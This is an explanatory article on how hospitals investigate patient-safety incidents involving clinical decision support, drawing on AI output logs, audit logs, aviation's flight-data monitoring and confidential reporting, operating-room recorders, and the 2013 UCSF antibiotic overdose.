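# Root-cause review after incidents in AI-assisted clinical care

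## What an incident review asks and what clinical AI leaves on record

A root-cause review is a structured inquiry that a hospital or clinic holds after something has gone wrong in a patient's care. The reviewers reconstruct what happened and look for the conditions that made it likely. If the staff were using decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, the reviewers may have extra evidence, because a computer can store the advice and traces of what the staff did next. Decision support can be based on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model.

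In an invented case, a 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. During the night his temperature and pulse rise and his blood pressure falls. At 02:11 a program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, produces a warning. A doctor orders antibiotics at 04:52, a nurse gives the first dose at 05:20, and by breakfast the man is in intensive care. The order came 2 hours and 41 minutes after the warning. Whether the doctor ignored the warning and whether the delay put the man in intensive care are separate questions, and reviewers can't answer either from the times alone.

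### Terms, and the purpose of a review

What happened to the man that night counts as an incident under NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which governs how NHS-funded services in England respond to such events. The framework defines an incident as any unintended or unexpected event in care that harmed or could have harmed a patient. The definition explicitly includes omissions, and a reviewer would suspect one here.

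A near miss is an incident that someone caught in time, or that by luck did no harm. Definitions differ on whether it can include an incident that reached the patient. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) counts only incidents that never did. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, also includes cases such as a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and happens not to react. Anyone comparing near-miss figures from two hospitals has to check which definition each uses.

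A missed step is an action that staff should have taken, given the information available at the time, but took too late or not at all. Considering only that information helps avoid hindsight bias, the habit of judging a decision by an outcome that nobody could yet see. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely, such as one doctor covering three wards or a sepsis warning that looks just like forty less urgent ones.

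The phrase "root cause" suggests a single underlying fault. In WHO's definition of root cause analysis, reviewers repeatedly ask "why?" until they reach the underlying causes. NHS England has moved away from this approach. The current version of its *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) argues that, although the method's designers meant it to cover whole systems, it has in practice encouraged simple chains of cause and effect. The guide tells reviewers to explore several interacting factors instead.

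The purpose of an incident review is learning. The NHS framework excludes blame and culpability from it, along with any ruling on whether the harm was preventable or what the patient died of. Those questions may go to a coroner, the police, an employer or a professional regulator, who must pursue them separately. WHO's practical reason for keeping punishment out is that staff who fear it will not admit mistakes, which leaves the source of danger in place for the next patient. The evidence is harder to keep separate. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (2025) points out that lawyers can use the record system's time stamps in malpractice cases. A doctor who talks openly to reviewers may therefore wonder who else will read the same entries.

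### Four records

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) argue in *After harm involving AI* that harm involving AI does not need its own kind of inquiry. Reviewers have never had full access to a clinician's thoughts, and they likewise do not need to examine every internal computation of a program. They need enough evidence to explain how its output entered the decision. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this may require new duties to log evidence, keep it and give reviewers access to it. Four records can supply much of this evidence.

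The AI output log records what the software received, what it returned, when, and in which version. Practice varies, and the most detailed descriptions of such logs are still proposals. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry would contain the time, the user, the question, the patient data that the program consulted, the reference documents it retrieved, its intermediate steps and its final output. The patient data would appear only as cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a reviewer check a copy of the data but not read the data from the log, so someone must also keep the originals. Originals are not always kept. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* (2025), part of a dispute over AI-written notes, observes that clinics do not routinely keep transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients.

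An incident review needs the software's version number, which is easy to overlook. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, so the program a reviewer tests in June may not be the one that ran in March. Reviewers also should not treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review of AI agents that analyse tissue images, cautions that such traces do not by themselves demonstrate faithful interpretation.

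A display log lists what the screen showed and what the user clicked. The possible responses to a warning typically include acknowledging, deferring or dismissing it, opening a set of suggested orders, placing an order, and documenting a diagnosis, all of which *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) categorized. The log does not establish that anyone read the warning. In a small usability test reported in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), seven of twelve clinicians did not quickly notice a warning that appeared without interrupting their work, and the researchers had to point it out.

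The audit log is the health record system's time-stamped list of who opened, wrote or ordered what. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes a few real rows, in which a health worker opens a patient's list of past encounters at 2:15:00 and a list of orders at 2:18:23. The log doesn't show what the worker did in the three minutes and 23 seconds between. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) reviewed 102 studies built on such data in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* and describe this problem, since the person may have been reading or may have walked away. Researchers choose a rule for handling these gaps, and only eight of the 102 articles reported any validation of their measures.

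Audit logs are also poorly suited to incident review because they were designed to police access to records. In *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, the log entries identified the patient but not always the episode of care, and the researchers excluded patients who had several episodes in one month.

The clinical chart, finally, contains the measurements, notes, orders and drug records that staff use to share information about the patient. It may include a clinician's reasons, if somebody wrote them down. The display log may include them too, where a warning has a field for them. The chart is the least automatic of the four records. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters.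 Observation corroborated only 53.2% of the body systems that the physicians documented as examined, and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms they documented as asked about. The researchers conclude only that some notes may not reflect what the physician did. Even so, a line in the chart reading "abdomen soft" is weaker evidence of an examination than it looks.

Joined together, the four records of the invented case give this timeline:

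| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Clinical chart | Nurse enters temperature 38.7 °C, pulse 118, blood pressure 96/58; gives 01:40 as the time of measurement |
| 02:11 | AI output log | Version 4.2 receives these values and yesterday's blood count; returns "high risk of sepsis: measure lactate, consider antibiotics" |
| 02:11 | Display log | Warning enters the on-call doctor's task list |
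| 02:34 | Audit log | Doctor opens the patient's record, then the test results |
| 02:35 | Display log | Warning appears on the doctor's screen; doctor clicks "dismiss" after four seconds |
| 02:36–04:49 | Audit log | No entry by the doctor in this patient's record |
| 04:52 | Audit log | Doctor orders a lactate test and antibiotics |
| 05:20 | Clinical chart | Nurse records the first dose of antibiotic |

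These records have to be joined with care, because their clocks may disagree. If the display log's clock ran two minutes slow, the doctor would have dismissed the warning at 02:37, after her last recorded activity in the patient's record rather than in the middle of it. American certification rules address this problem. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, guidance from the federal office for health information technology, requires synchronised clocks and enough detail for a "forensic reconstruction" of changes to a patient's chart, though those changes are only part of what happens to the patient.

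### From information to action

Six steps separated the man's falling blood pressure from his first dose of antibiotic: entering information, generating advice, displaying the advice, seeing it, making a decision and carrying it out. The delay could have arisen at any of them. The table gives one possible explanation for each step, though the timeline above would already rule out some of them.

| Link | How the antibiotic could come late | Where a reviewer would look |
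|---|---|---|
| Information entered | The nurse measures at 01:40 but reaches a computer only at 02:10 | Chart, for both times; interview, for the reason |
| Advice generated | An update has cut the program off from pulse readings, and it rates the risk as low | AI output log |
| Advice displayed | The warning goes to a doctor whose shift ended at midnight | Display log and staff rota |
| Advice seen | The doctor is hunting for a potassium result and clears the warning unread | Interview; the four seconds are only a hint |
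| Decision made | The doctor reads the warning and puts the fever down to the operation | Interview, or a note in the chart |
| Action carried out | The doctor orders antibiotics at once, but the ward has run out of the drug | Order and drug records |

Each row calls for a different remedy, although the patient's experience is the same in all of them. Training doctors would not help if the warning went to someone asleep at home. If the advice was never generated or never displayed, the doctor on duty may not have missed any step, and the omission lies with whoever should have tested the update or corrected the list of recipients. Attributing the fever to the operation may also have been a reasonable judgement given what the doctor knew, in which case it was not a missed step, however bad the outcome.

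Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a similar five-stage pathway to harm, from a weakness in the data or design to injury, and add that real events may branch, repeat or skip stages. They also stress that correct advice can cause harm, for instance by producing more referrals than a service can handle, and that wrong advice doesn't always do so.

A reviewer therefore also needs to establish from the record whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both questions for 382 medication warnings in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records and judged only 28 of the warnings appropriate to the patient. Physicians had followed 13 of these and wrongly overridden (proceeded against) the other 15. Of the 354 inappropriate warnings,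 physicians had rightly overridden 340 and responded wrongly to eight. The panel could not judge the responses to the remaining six, partly because the system, unlike some that use pop-up warnings, did not prompt physicians for a reason.

The sample came from 20 drugs whose warnings physicians often overrode, so the proportions are weak evidence about warnings in general. The reviewers' judgements of whether the physician had responded properly were also shaky. Their initial agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their differences by discussion. In any log, "override" records what the physician did, not whether it was correct. The reviewers judged the great majority of overrides in this sample to be correct.

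In the same study, the log was misleading even about what physicians did. Going by the log alone, they accepted 182 of the 382 warnings, because they withdrew or changed the order. But the charts showed that many then prescribed the identical drug again within 48 hours, which the researchers counted as an override. The study's totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

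### Sequence and reasons

Even a complete and correct log records only the order of events, unless the warning asked the clinician for a reason. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) traced 799 medication warnings that a Massachusetts medical group sent to primary care physicians' electronic inboxes in 2010 and 2011, after older patients came home from hospital. In 208 cases, the physician went to the patient's record within five minutes of opening the warning. In another 330, the physician did something in the record by the end of the next day, and in the remaining 261 the log showed no action by then.

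Some physicians may have opened the record because the patient had an appointment that day, so the 538 cases may not all be successes. According to the paper, causality is difficult to prove from such data. The other 261 cases are not necessarily missed steps. Most of the warnings, 593 of the 799, only conveyed information and left any action to the physician's judgement, so doing nothing could be the right response.

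The study also used logs to examine workload. The researchers reconstructed each inbox as it stood when the warning arrived by collecting the previous year's messages and removing those the physician had already completed. In the fullest quarter of cases, more than 157 notifications were waiting. Only the type of warning, not the number of notifications waiting, had a statistically significant association with whether the physician turned to the patient's record immediately. This is weak evidence that workload was harmless, because an inbox count leaves out the waiting room, phone calls and all other work away from the screen.

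In the invented case, what the reviewers conclude depends on that missing part. Suppose the doctor tells them that she ran to a cardiac arrest two floors down at 02:36 and could not leave until 04:45. Or suppose she says she read the warning but thought a fever was unremarkable on the second day after bowel surgery. She phoned the ward to ask for fresh readings in an hour, but the nurse, alone with eleven patients, never managed to take them. Both accounts fit all eight lines of the timeline. The first would lead the reviewers to examine emergency cover at night, while the second would lead them to examine nurse staffing and phone requests that leave no record. Neither account settles whether antibiotics at 02:40 would have kept the man out of intensive care, since no record shows how his illness would have progressed with them.

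Interviews are also limited because memories fade. WHO notes that staff are often too busy to take part, so local reviews rely on whatever information is easy to get. Stored logs make this more tempting. But reviewers can check interviews and logs against each other. If the doctor says she was at a cardiac arrest, for example, her name should appear in the other patient's record that night. NHS England also asks reviewers to study everyday work, meaning how staff routinely adapt to the conditions they face. The display log could show that doctors on this ward dismiss most night-time warnings within a few seconds. Reviewers would then have to interview and observe those doctors to learn whether they have stopped reading the warnings or clear the screen and come back to the patient later.

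## Aviation: flight-data monitoring and confidential reports

Airlines have combined recorded flight data with accounts from the people involved for decades, and hospitals have tried to copy them. An airliner records its speed, height and position throughout every flight, so an airline can find out how often its crews depart from a rule, even when nothing goes wrong. To learn why, the airline has to ask the crews, and they have to believe that they will not lose their licences for answering honestly.

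### How flight-data monitoring works

Flight-data monitoring is the routine analysis of recordings from ordinary flights. In the United States it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, describes the process in its guidance *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Airlines join voluntarily (FAA filing, 2026).

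Flight-data monitoring can use data from the crash-resistant recorder that investigators recover after an accident. Many aircraft also carry a quick access recorder, from which maintenance staff can easily retrieve data. It may record more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, most of them once a second. Staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or a wireless link sends it automatically.

Software on the ground then compares each flight's data with limits the airline has based on its own procedures and on what the manufacturer allows, and flags an exceedance when a measurement passes its limit. The limit might be a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach, or a bank angle of 45 degrees, with a higher severity level at 60. The software also takes some measurements on every flight, even if nothing passed a limit, such as the highest speed on final approach. These measurements give the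 airline a base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable flights, including those that ended well. Hospital reviewers who start from one harmed patient usually don't have a base rate.

Analysts next check whether each exceedance was genuine. A faulty sensor or a missing software update can produce a false one, but accurate data can also be misleading. If a crew switches to a parallel runway late in the approach, the aircraft leaves the original runway's radio beam and the software flags the deviation, even though the crew flew as intended. The FAA warns that validation tends to take much longer than airlines expect.

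Early in the process, the airline hides any details that could identify the crew. For a limited time, only one person, the gatekeeper, can still trace an exceedance to a particular flight. The gatekeeper is typically an airline captain chosen by the pilots' union, and nobody may follow up with an individual pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. The gatekeeper usually contacts a crew only when the data leave the circumstances unclear. Under a Department of Transportation rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, airlines must give the FAA summary data.

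The FAA considers pooled data more valuable than the detailed record of a single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends unusually fast at one airport, the cause is probably the approach to that airport rather than any one pilot. A national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data across airlines. The data stay on separate private servers without names, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. ASIAS analysts can query all the servers together and combine the results with written reports.

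A hospital could treat the invented sepsis case in the same way. If it set a limit of one hour between a high-risk warning and an order for antibiotics, the doctor's delay of 2 hours and 41 minutes would exceed it. An analyst would check the clocks and the chart, and a gatekeeper whom the doctors trusted would phone her and might hear about the cardiac arrest. If the same thing had happened on forty other nights, the hospital would have good reason to examine its emergency cover. Setting the limit would be harder than measuring the delay, because some warnings are wrong, and a doctor who rightly withheld antibiotics would exceed the limit too.

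### The unstable approach

An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path, at the right speed and ready to land by the time it descends to a set height. If it isn't, most airlines require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimated from earlier studies that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that 95% to 97% of the crews concerned land anyway. Out of 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 are unstable, and about 10 to 20 of those end in a go-around.

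These percentages depend on what analysts count as unstable. Most airlines' rules require a go-around when even one measurement is outside its limit. Some airlines set their software to report an approach only when at least two are, and ASIAS requires more than two. A crew can therefore break the rule without appearing in the count. A couple of airlines also told the project that their crews went around almost every time they should have, so compliance is not low everywhere.

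Under the rules, almost every unstable landing includes a missed step. Yet the great majority of these landings end safely, and going around is also risky. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Still, *Examining Unstable Approaches*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists unstable approaches as a factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. Blajev and Curtis also cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft ran off the runway. Its analysts judged that a go-around would have avoided 83% of them. But those analysts knew how each flight had ended. Just over half of the landing excursions also followed a fully stable approach, so those crews had no reason to go around at the set height.

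Flight data couldn't explain why so many crews continued unstable approaches, so the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots online for the project. If a pilot had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which event the pilot would describe. The table gives some of the pilots' answers.

| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
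|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Fatigue (scale of 1 to 6) | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (scale of 1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right (scale of 1 to 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Wind shear during the approach | 20% | 13% |
| Poor view of the runway or its surroundings | 19% | 10% |

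Most of the pilots who landed had not felt in much danger, and only 46% had discussed going around. Fatigue, which an investigator might well suspect, did not differ significantly between the groups. Pilots generally regarded the criteria for going around as unrealistic. Only 45% of those describing a landing said that their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

Flight recorders don't capture these opinions, but they affect which remedy would work. Teaching crews to fly more stable approaches would not persuade pilots who think the rule is wrong. Blajev and Curtis recommended revising the criteria and installing automatic alerts in the cockpit. They also wanted managers to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

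The survey is weaker evidence about causes than its random selection might suggest. The researchers randomised which event each pilot described, but the pilots had decided for themselves whether to go around, on average about three years earlier. The approaches that ended in go-arounds also had worse weather, so pilots may have perceived them as riskier partly because they were. And pilots who went around have some reason to remember the approach as dangerous. Still, as with the overridden medication warnings in Seoul, the pilots' answers leave open the possibility that when nearly everyone doesn't follow a rule, the rule is partly at fault.

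### Confidential reports

A flight recorder doesn't capture a confusing chart, or a mistake that a colleague noticed and corrected. American aviation relies on people to report these. The FAA began collecting reports itself in 1975, but according to AOPA, it had received none after six months. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the body that could punish its members, and proposed NASA as a neutral recipient. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

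Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics, ground staff and drone crews can all send reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 106,087 for 2023 and more than two million since the system began. The main incentive is limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension provided that:

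- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, forbids the FAA to use the reports themselves in enforcement, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department without processing them, as the FAA's *Business Rules* explain. The system therefore covers mostly near misses and hazards, while a hospital often holds a root-cause review because a patient has already been harmed.

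Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can correct it. After one such warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Analysts sometimes phone the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, remove all identifying details from the record and destroy the original. Fewer than a fifth of reports go into the database.

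Destroying the originals protects reporters well, but afterwards nobody can compare a report with the recording of the same flight. A gatekeeper keeps that comparison possible for a while. In AI-assisted care, reviewers need to compare the clinician's account with the AI output log for the same patient, so the gatekeeper is the more useful model.

The number of reports also doesn't measure risk. NASA received about 400 a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. The annual total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA gives other reasons for caution. Some people have never heard of the system, and others report mainly to reduce their own culpability. NASA does not investigate most reports, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably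 from the flight recorder. The FAA advises against using the reports to establish trends, though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

Calculating an incident rate requires a denominator. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) lists aircraft departures, passenger departures and flight hours as the ones aviation has typically used. NASA had surveyed pilots to track how often safety incidents occurred, but an outside review concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends, as Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*.

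### Hospitals try both methods

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, copied the reporting system almost directly. It signed an agreement with NASA in May 2000 (Connell, 2002, *The NASA/VA Collaboration to Improve Patient Safety*). The resulting Patient Safety Reporting System reached most VA facilities in 2002, and SpaceNews reported at the time that it complemented the VA's internal reporting. Staff mailed NASA a form describing the event, what they believed had caused it and how to prevent it from happening again. NASA processed the forms and removed names. The form excluded crimes, deliberately unsafe acts and suspected abuse of patients.

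The VA particularly wanted reports of near misses. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems* put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as events that caused harm, a range so wide that the true ratio was unknown.

The VA still had its contract with NASA at the start of 2009. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* website now describes the system as "available to collaborate" with private and federal hospitals, but its contact page marks requests for reporting forms as under revision, so the system may have few or no users. NASA's *Supporting Statement* for renewing approval of its voluntary reporting systems gives aviation and railways as its examples. VA staff now use an internal application shared with the armed forces' health service (Defense Health Agency, 2024).

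The VA had internal reporting all along and may have decided that one system was enough, so none of this shows that clinicians refused to report to an outsider. With an internal system, investigators can go back to the ward and its records. But the employer receives the reports, and pilots began to report only when the recipient had no power over them.

Surgeons have adapted the flight recorder for the operating room. The OR Black Box records video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data from the equipment. *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (Jung, Jüni and colleagues, 2020) covered 132 consecutive patients having planned keyhole surgery at one academic hospital. Expert analysts found a median of 20 errors and 138 auditory distractions per operation.

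Those numbers are hard to interpret because researchers have no common definition of a surgical error or distraction, whereas a bank angle of 45 degrees is the same for every airline. In *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 studies of operating-room recorders. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and its founder co-authored 13 of them. The pooled rate of distractions was about one a minute, but rates varied widely between studies, partly because definitions differed. The pooled error rate was 0.15 a minute, a very imprecise estimate whose 95% confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.31) includes impossible negative rates. Most of the studies aimed to show what the recorder could capture, so it remains unclear whether using it makes surgery safer.

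Video has given clearer results when used to check other records. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, assessed 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The hospital's checklist has 28 items, which the team should discuss before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. A nurse ticks them off on a computer. The health record showed 89% of the items as completed, but the video showed 47%.

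The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so some apparent omissions may have been silent checks. But silent checks don't make the team share information, which is part of the checklist's purpose. The video also showed that teams skipped the final stage in nine of the 45 operations, though the health record listed it as missing in only about three. This discrepancy resembles the one between emergency physicians' notes and what observers saw them do. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues used recordings from seven North American centres in *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* and also found that teams performed worse in the closing discussion.

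It is less clear whether better checklist performance protects patients. Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, used AI to score checklist performance on video for 4,581 patients at one Texas centre. Higher scores were associated with slightly lower mortality (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.98). But the study was retrospective, and a team rushing to save a very sick patient may have less time for the checklist. The patient's condition could then explain both the low score and the death.

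Researchers can't link a recording to the patient's later outcome unless someone knows whose operation it was. Siegel and colleagues suggest an "honest broker", who would hold the identities and give researchers only anonymous data, much as the gatekeeper protects pilots' identities. Such arrangements remain unusual because recording operations is itself unusual. *The OR black box in urology* (2026) describes systematic monitoring of performance during operations as still largely absent from routine surgery.

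### How far the comparison holds

Airlines can take many of their limits from a manual, because crews fly the same types of aircraft by standard procedures. Patients vary far more, and doctors disagree about how to treat them, so hospitals often have no agreed standard for setting limits.

Hospitals also lack the denominator they most want, whereas an airline knows how many approaches its crews flew. A hospital can count the warnings its software issued and the share doctors dismissed, but to learn how many dismissals were wrong, it must examine patients' records, as the panel in Seoul did. Patients who needed a warning and never received one are even harder to count.

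Pilots share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a personal reason to report hazards. Clinicians lack this reason because a surgeon's mistake injures only the patient. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, since nearly every crew on an unstable approach chose to land even though their own lives were at risk. Pilots' objections to the criteria for a stable approach also show that aviation's standards are less settled than doctors who admire them may assume.

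Teodor Grantcharov, the surgeon who invented the OR Black Box, concedes that "our patients are not aircraft", but says in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Black boxes landing in operating rooms* that much of aviation's method is transferable, including its culture and its constant search for safer practice. As the inventor, he is likely to favor this view, but the Copenhagen study supports him where a team has agreed on the steps in advance. A recording can then show whether the team followed them, however unusual the patient.

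In AI-assisted care, a hospital could automatically check some things for every patient, such as whether the warning went to the doctor on duty and whether the hospital was running the version it had approved. It could then work out a base rate. Whether the doctor in the invented case should have ordered antibiotics at 02:35 is a clinical judgement, so reviewers would still have to interview her. She may answer more freely if someone like a gatekeeper asks and the law keeps her answer out of court.

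## Hospital root-cause analysis, worked on a 2013 antibiotic overdose

A hospital review usually starts with one harmed patient and works backwards, so its findings depend on how far back the reviewers go. A 2013 overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is a good example because several safeguards failed in a row and the hospital let one of its senior physicians, Robert Wachter, publish the details. Wachter interviewed everyone involved for a book, *The Digital Doctor*, and retold the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The decision support was the simplest kind, with fixed rules that warned staff when a dose looked too high.

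### How one tablet became 38 and a half

The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections. He had come in for a colonoscopy, and he normally took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. After the doctor placed an order, a pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160. The order screen could treat that number as either total milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is how doctors often calculate children's doses. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the system kept the unit from the previous order, which was milligrams per kilogram.

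The doctor had therefore ordered 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed, or one 160 mg tablet per kilogram. The system calculated a dose of 38½ tablets, about 6,160 mg, which implies that he weighed roughly 38.5 kg. The number the doctor typed was correct, but The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* attributes the overdose to a wrong number typed into a single field. A reviewer who accepted that account would investigate careless typing and might never examine the unit setting.

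The system showed the doctor an overdose warning, and she clicked out of it. The pharmacist then did the same. The pharmacist was working with three colleagues in a room the size of a camper van, and warnings kept appearing on other orders. A robot then packed the tablets. Wachter suggests that in the past, a technician pouring them from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked what was going on.

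The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the bar code on the first tablet, and the scanner indicated that the patient should get all the tablets. A bar-code check compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order, so it protects patients when a nurse departs from a correct order but makes a nurse more likely to follow a wrong one.

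The boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. Later he felt anxious, confused and numb all over. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived and spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### What computers recorded and what people explained

Published accounts don't give a source for every fact. Most of the events are the kind that hospital computers record, but the reasons for them had to come from people.

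| Step | Event of a kind that computers record | Explanation that came from people |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Doctor enters 160; unit stays at mg per kg | She meant 160 mg in total |
| Warning to doctor | Overdose warning appears; doctor closes it | Wachter blames the number of warnings |
| Warning to pharmacist | Overdose warning appears; pharmacist closes it | Cramped room, constant warnings, trust in the doctor |
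| Dispensing | Robot packs the tablets | |
| Bar-code check | Nurse scans the first tablet; scanner asks for the rest | She took this as a sign that the dose was right |
| Giving the drug | Nurse records the dose | Unfamiliar ward, busy head nurse, fear of looking foolish |

The right-hand column makes the nurse's decision easier to understand. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she used the check the hospital had given her. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that two professionals ignored correct warnings and a third gave an absurd dose.

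One weakness of the explanations is that Wachter collected them after everyone knew about the seizure. When he asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid the boy was for taking all the pills, and then she began to cry. She also told Wachter that she had known the order was strange. Hindsight bias may have strengthened that memory, and no log could show how much she doubted the order at the time.

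The case is also unusual because it is public. None of the staff lost their jobs, and they spoke to Wachter on condition that he changed their names. The university discussed the overdose openly in *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (UCSF, 2015). But in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), Wachter said he doubted he would have got permission if the boy had died. Detailed public accounts may therefore over-represent incidents that patients survive.

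### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings unread after most have proved unhelpful. According to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the vast majority of warnings from drug-ordering systems are clinically inconsequential. Clinicians should therefore ignore most of them, but doing so gets them used to ignoring the critical ones too.

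Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* gives UCSF's alert totals for one month. Doctors received 30,000 pop-up warnings. Pharmacists received 160,000, an average of about 220 an hour across all those on duty. Bedside monitors in intensive care produced another 2.5 million alarms.

The monitor figure is the most startling, but it has little to do with an antibiotic order on an ordinary ward. Alarm totals also depend on what researchers count. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* cites a study in which monitors at 66 intensive-care beds produced more than two million alarms in a month, and puts this at 187 per patient per day. Two million alarms would be about 1,000 per bed per day, so the figure of 187 can cover only some of them. It works out to about one alarm every eight minutes, close to the rate Wachter gives for alarms that staff can hear. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the same study,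 *Insights into the problem of alarm fatigue with physiologic monitor devices*, reports that the vast majority of these alarms were false.

Hospital-wide totals make alert fatigue a plausible contributing factor at UCSF, but they can't prove it explains these two dismissals. Reviewers would want to know how many warnings this pharmacist had received during the shift and how many the pharmacist had dismissed. Audit logs could also give a rough measure of the workload. The pharmacist might still have read the warning and rejected it out of trust in the doctor, which would be a different problem from alert fatigue.

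Incident statistics can miss alert fatigue. In AHRQ PSNet's *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, Wachter mentions a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He suspects the true share is higher. If a clinician misses one warning among 57 others that day, whoever classifies the error may record it as a human mistake because the software worked as designed.

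Wachter recommends reviewing each warning and removing those that people always dismiss. This is sensible, but the dismissal rate can mislead when one rule covers both trivial and dangerous errors. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports, from a talk by Wachter, that UCSF's system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. If doctors had rightly dismissed hundreds of warnings about slightly high doses, removing the rule would also have removed the warning about a dose 38 times too high. It would be better to silence the rule for small excesses and make its warnings much harder to dismiss for large ones.

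It is easier to avoid having too many alerts than to remove them later. AHRQ PSNet's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* advises hospitals to start with a few types of warning, because it is hard to decide which to remove once there are too many. Some hospitals have still managed to remove alerts. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a team that switched off its early-warning alerts for deteriorating children because staff were already noticing the deterioration sooner. This and other changes cut the time staff spent on alerts from 143 to 65 hours a month, and the hospital saw no evidence that staff were slower to call for help. However, the hospital was reporting on its own project, and a rare missed deterioration could take years to show up.

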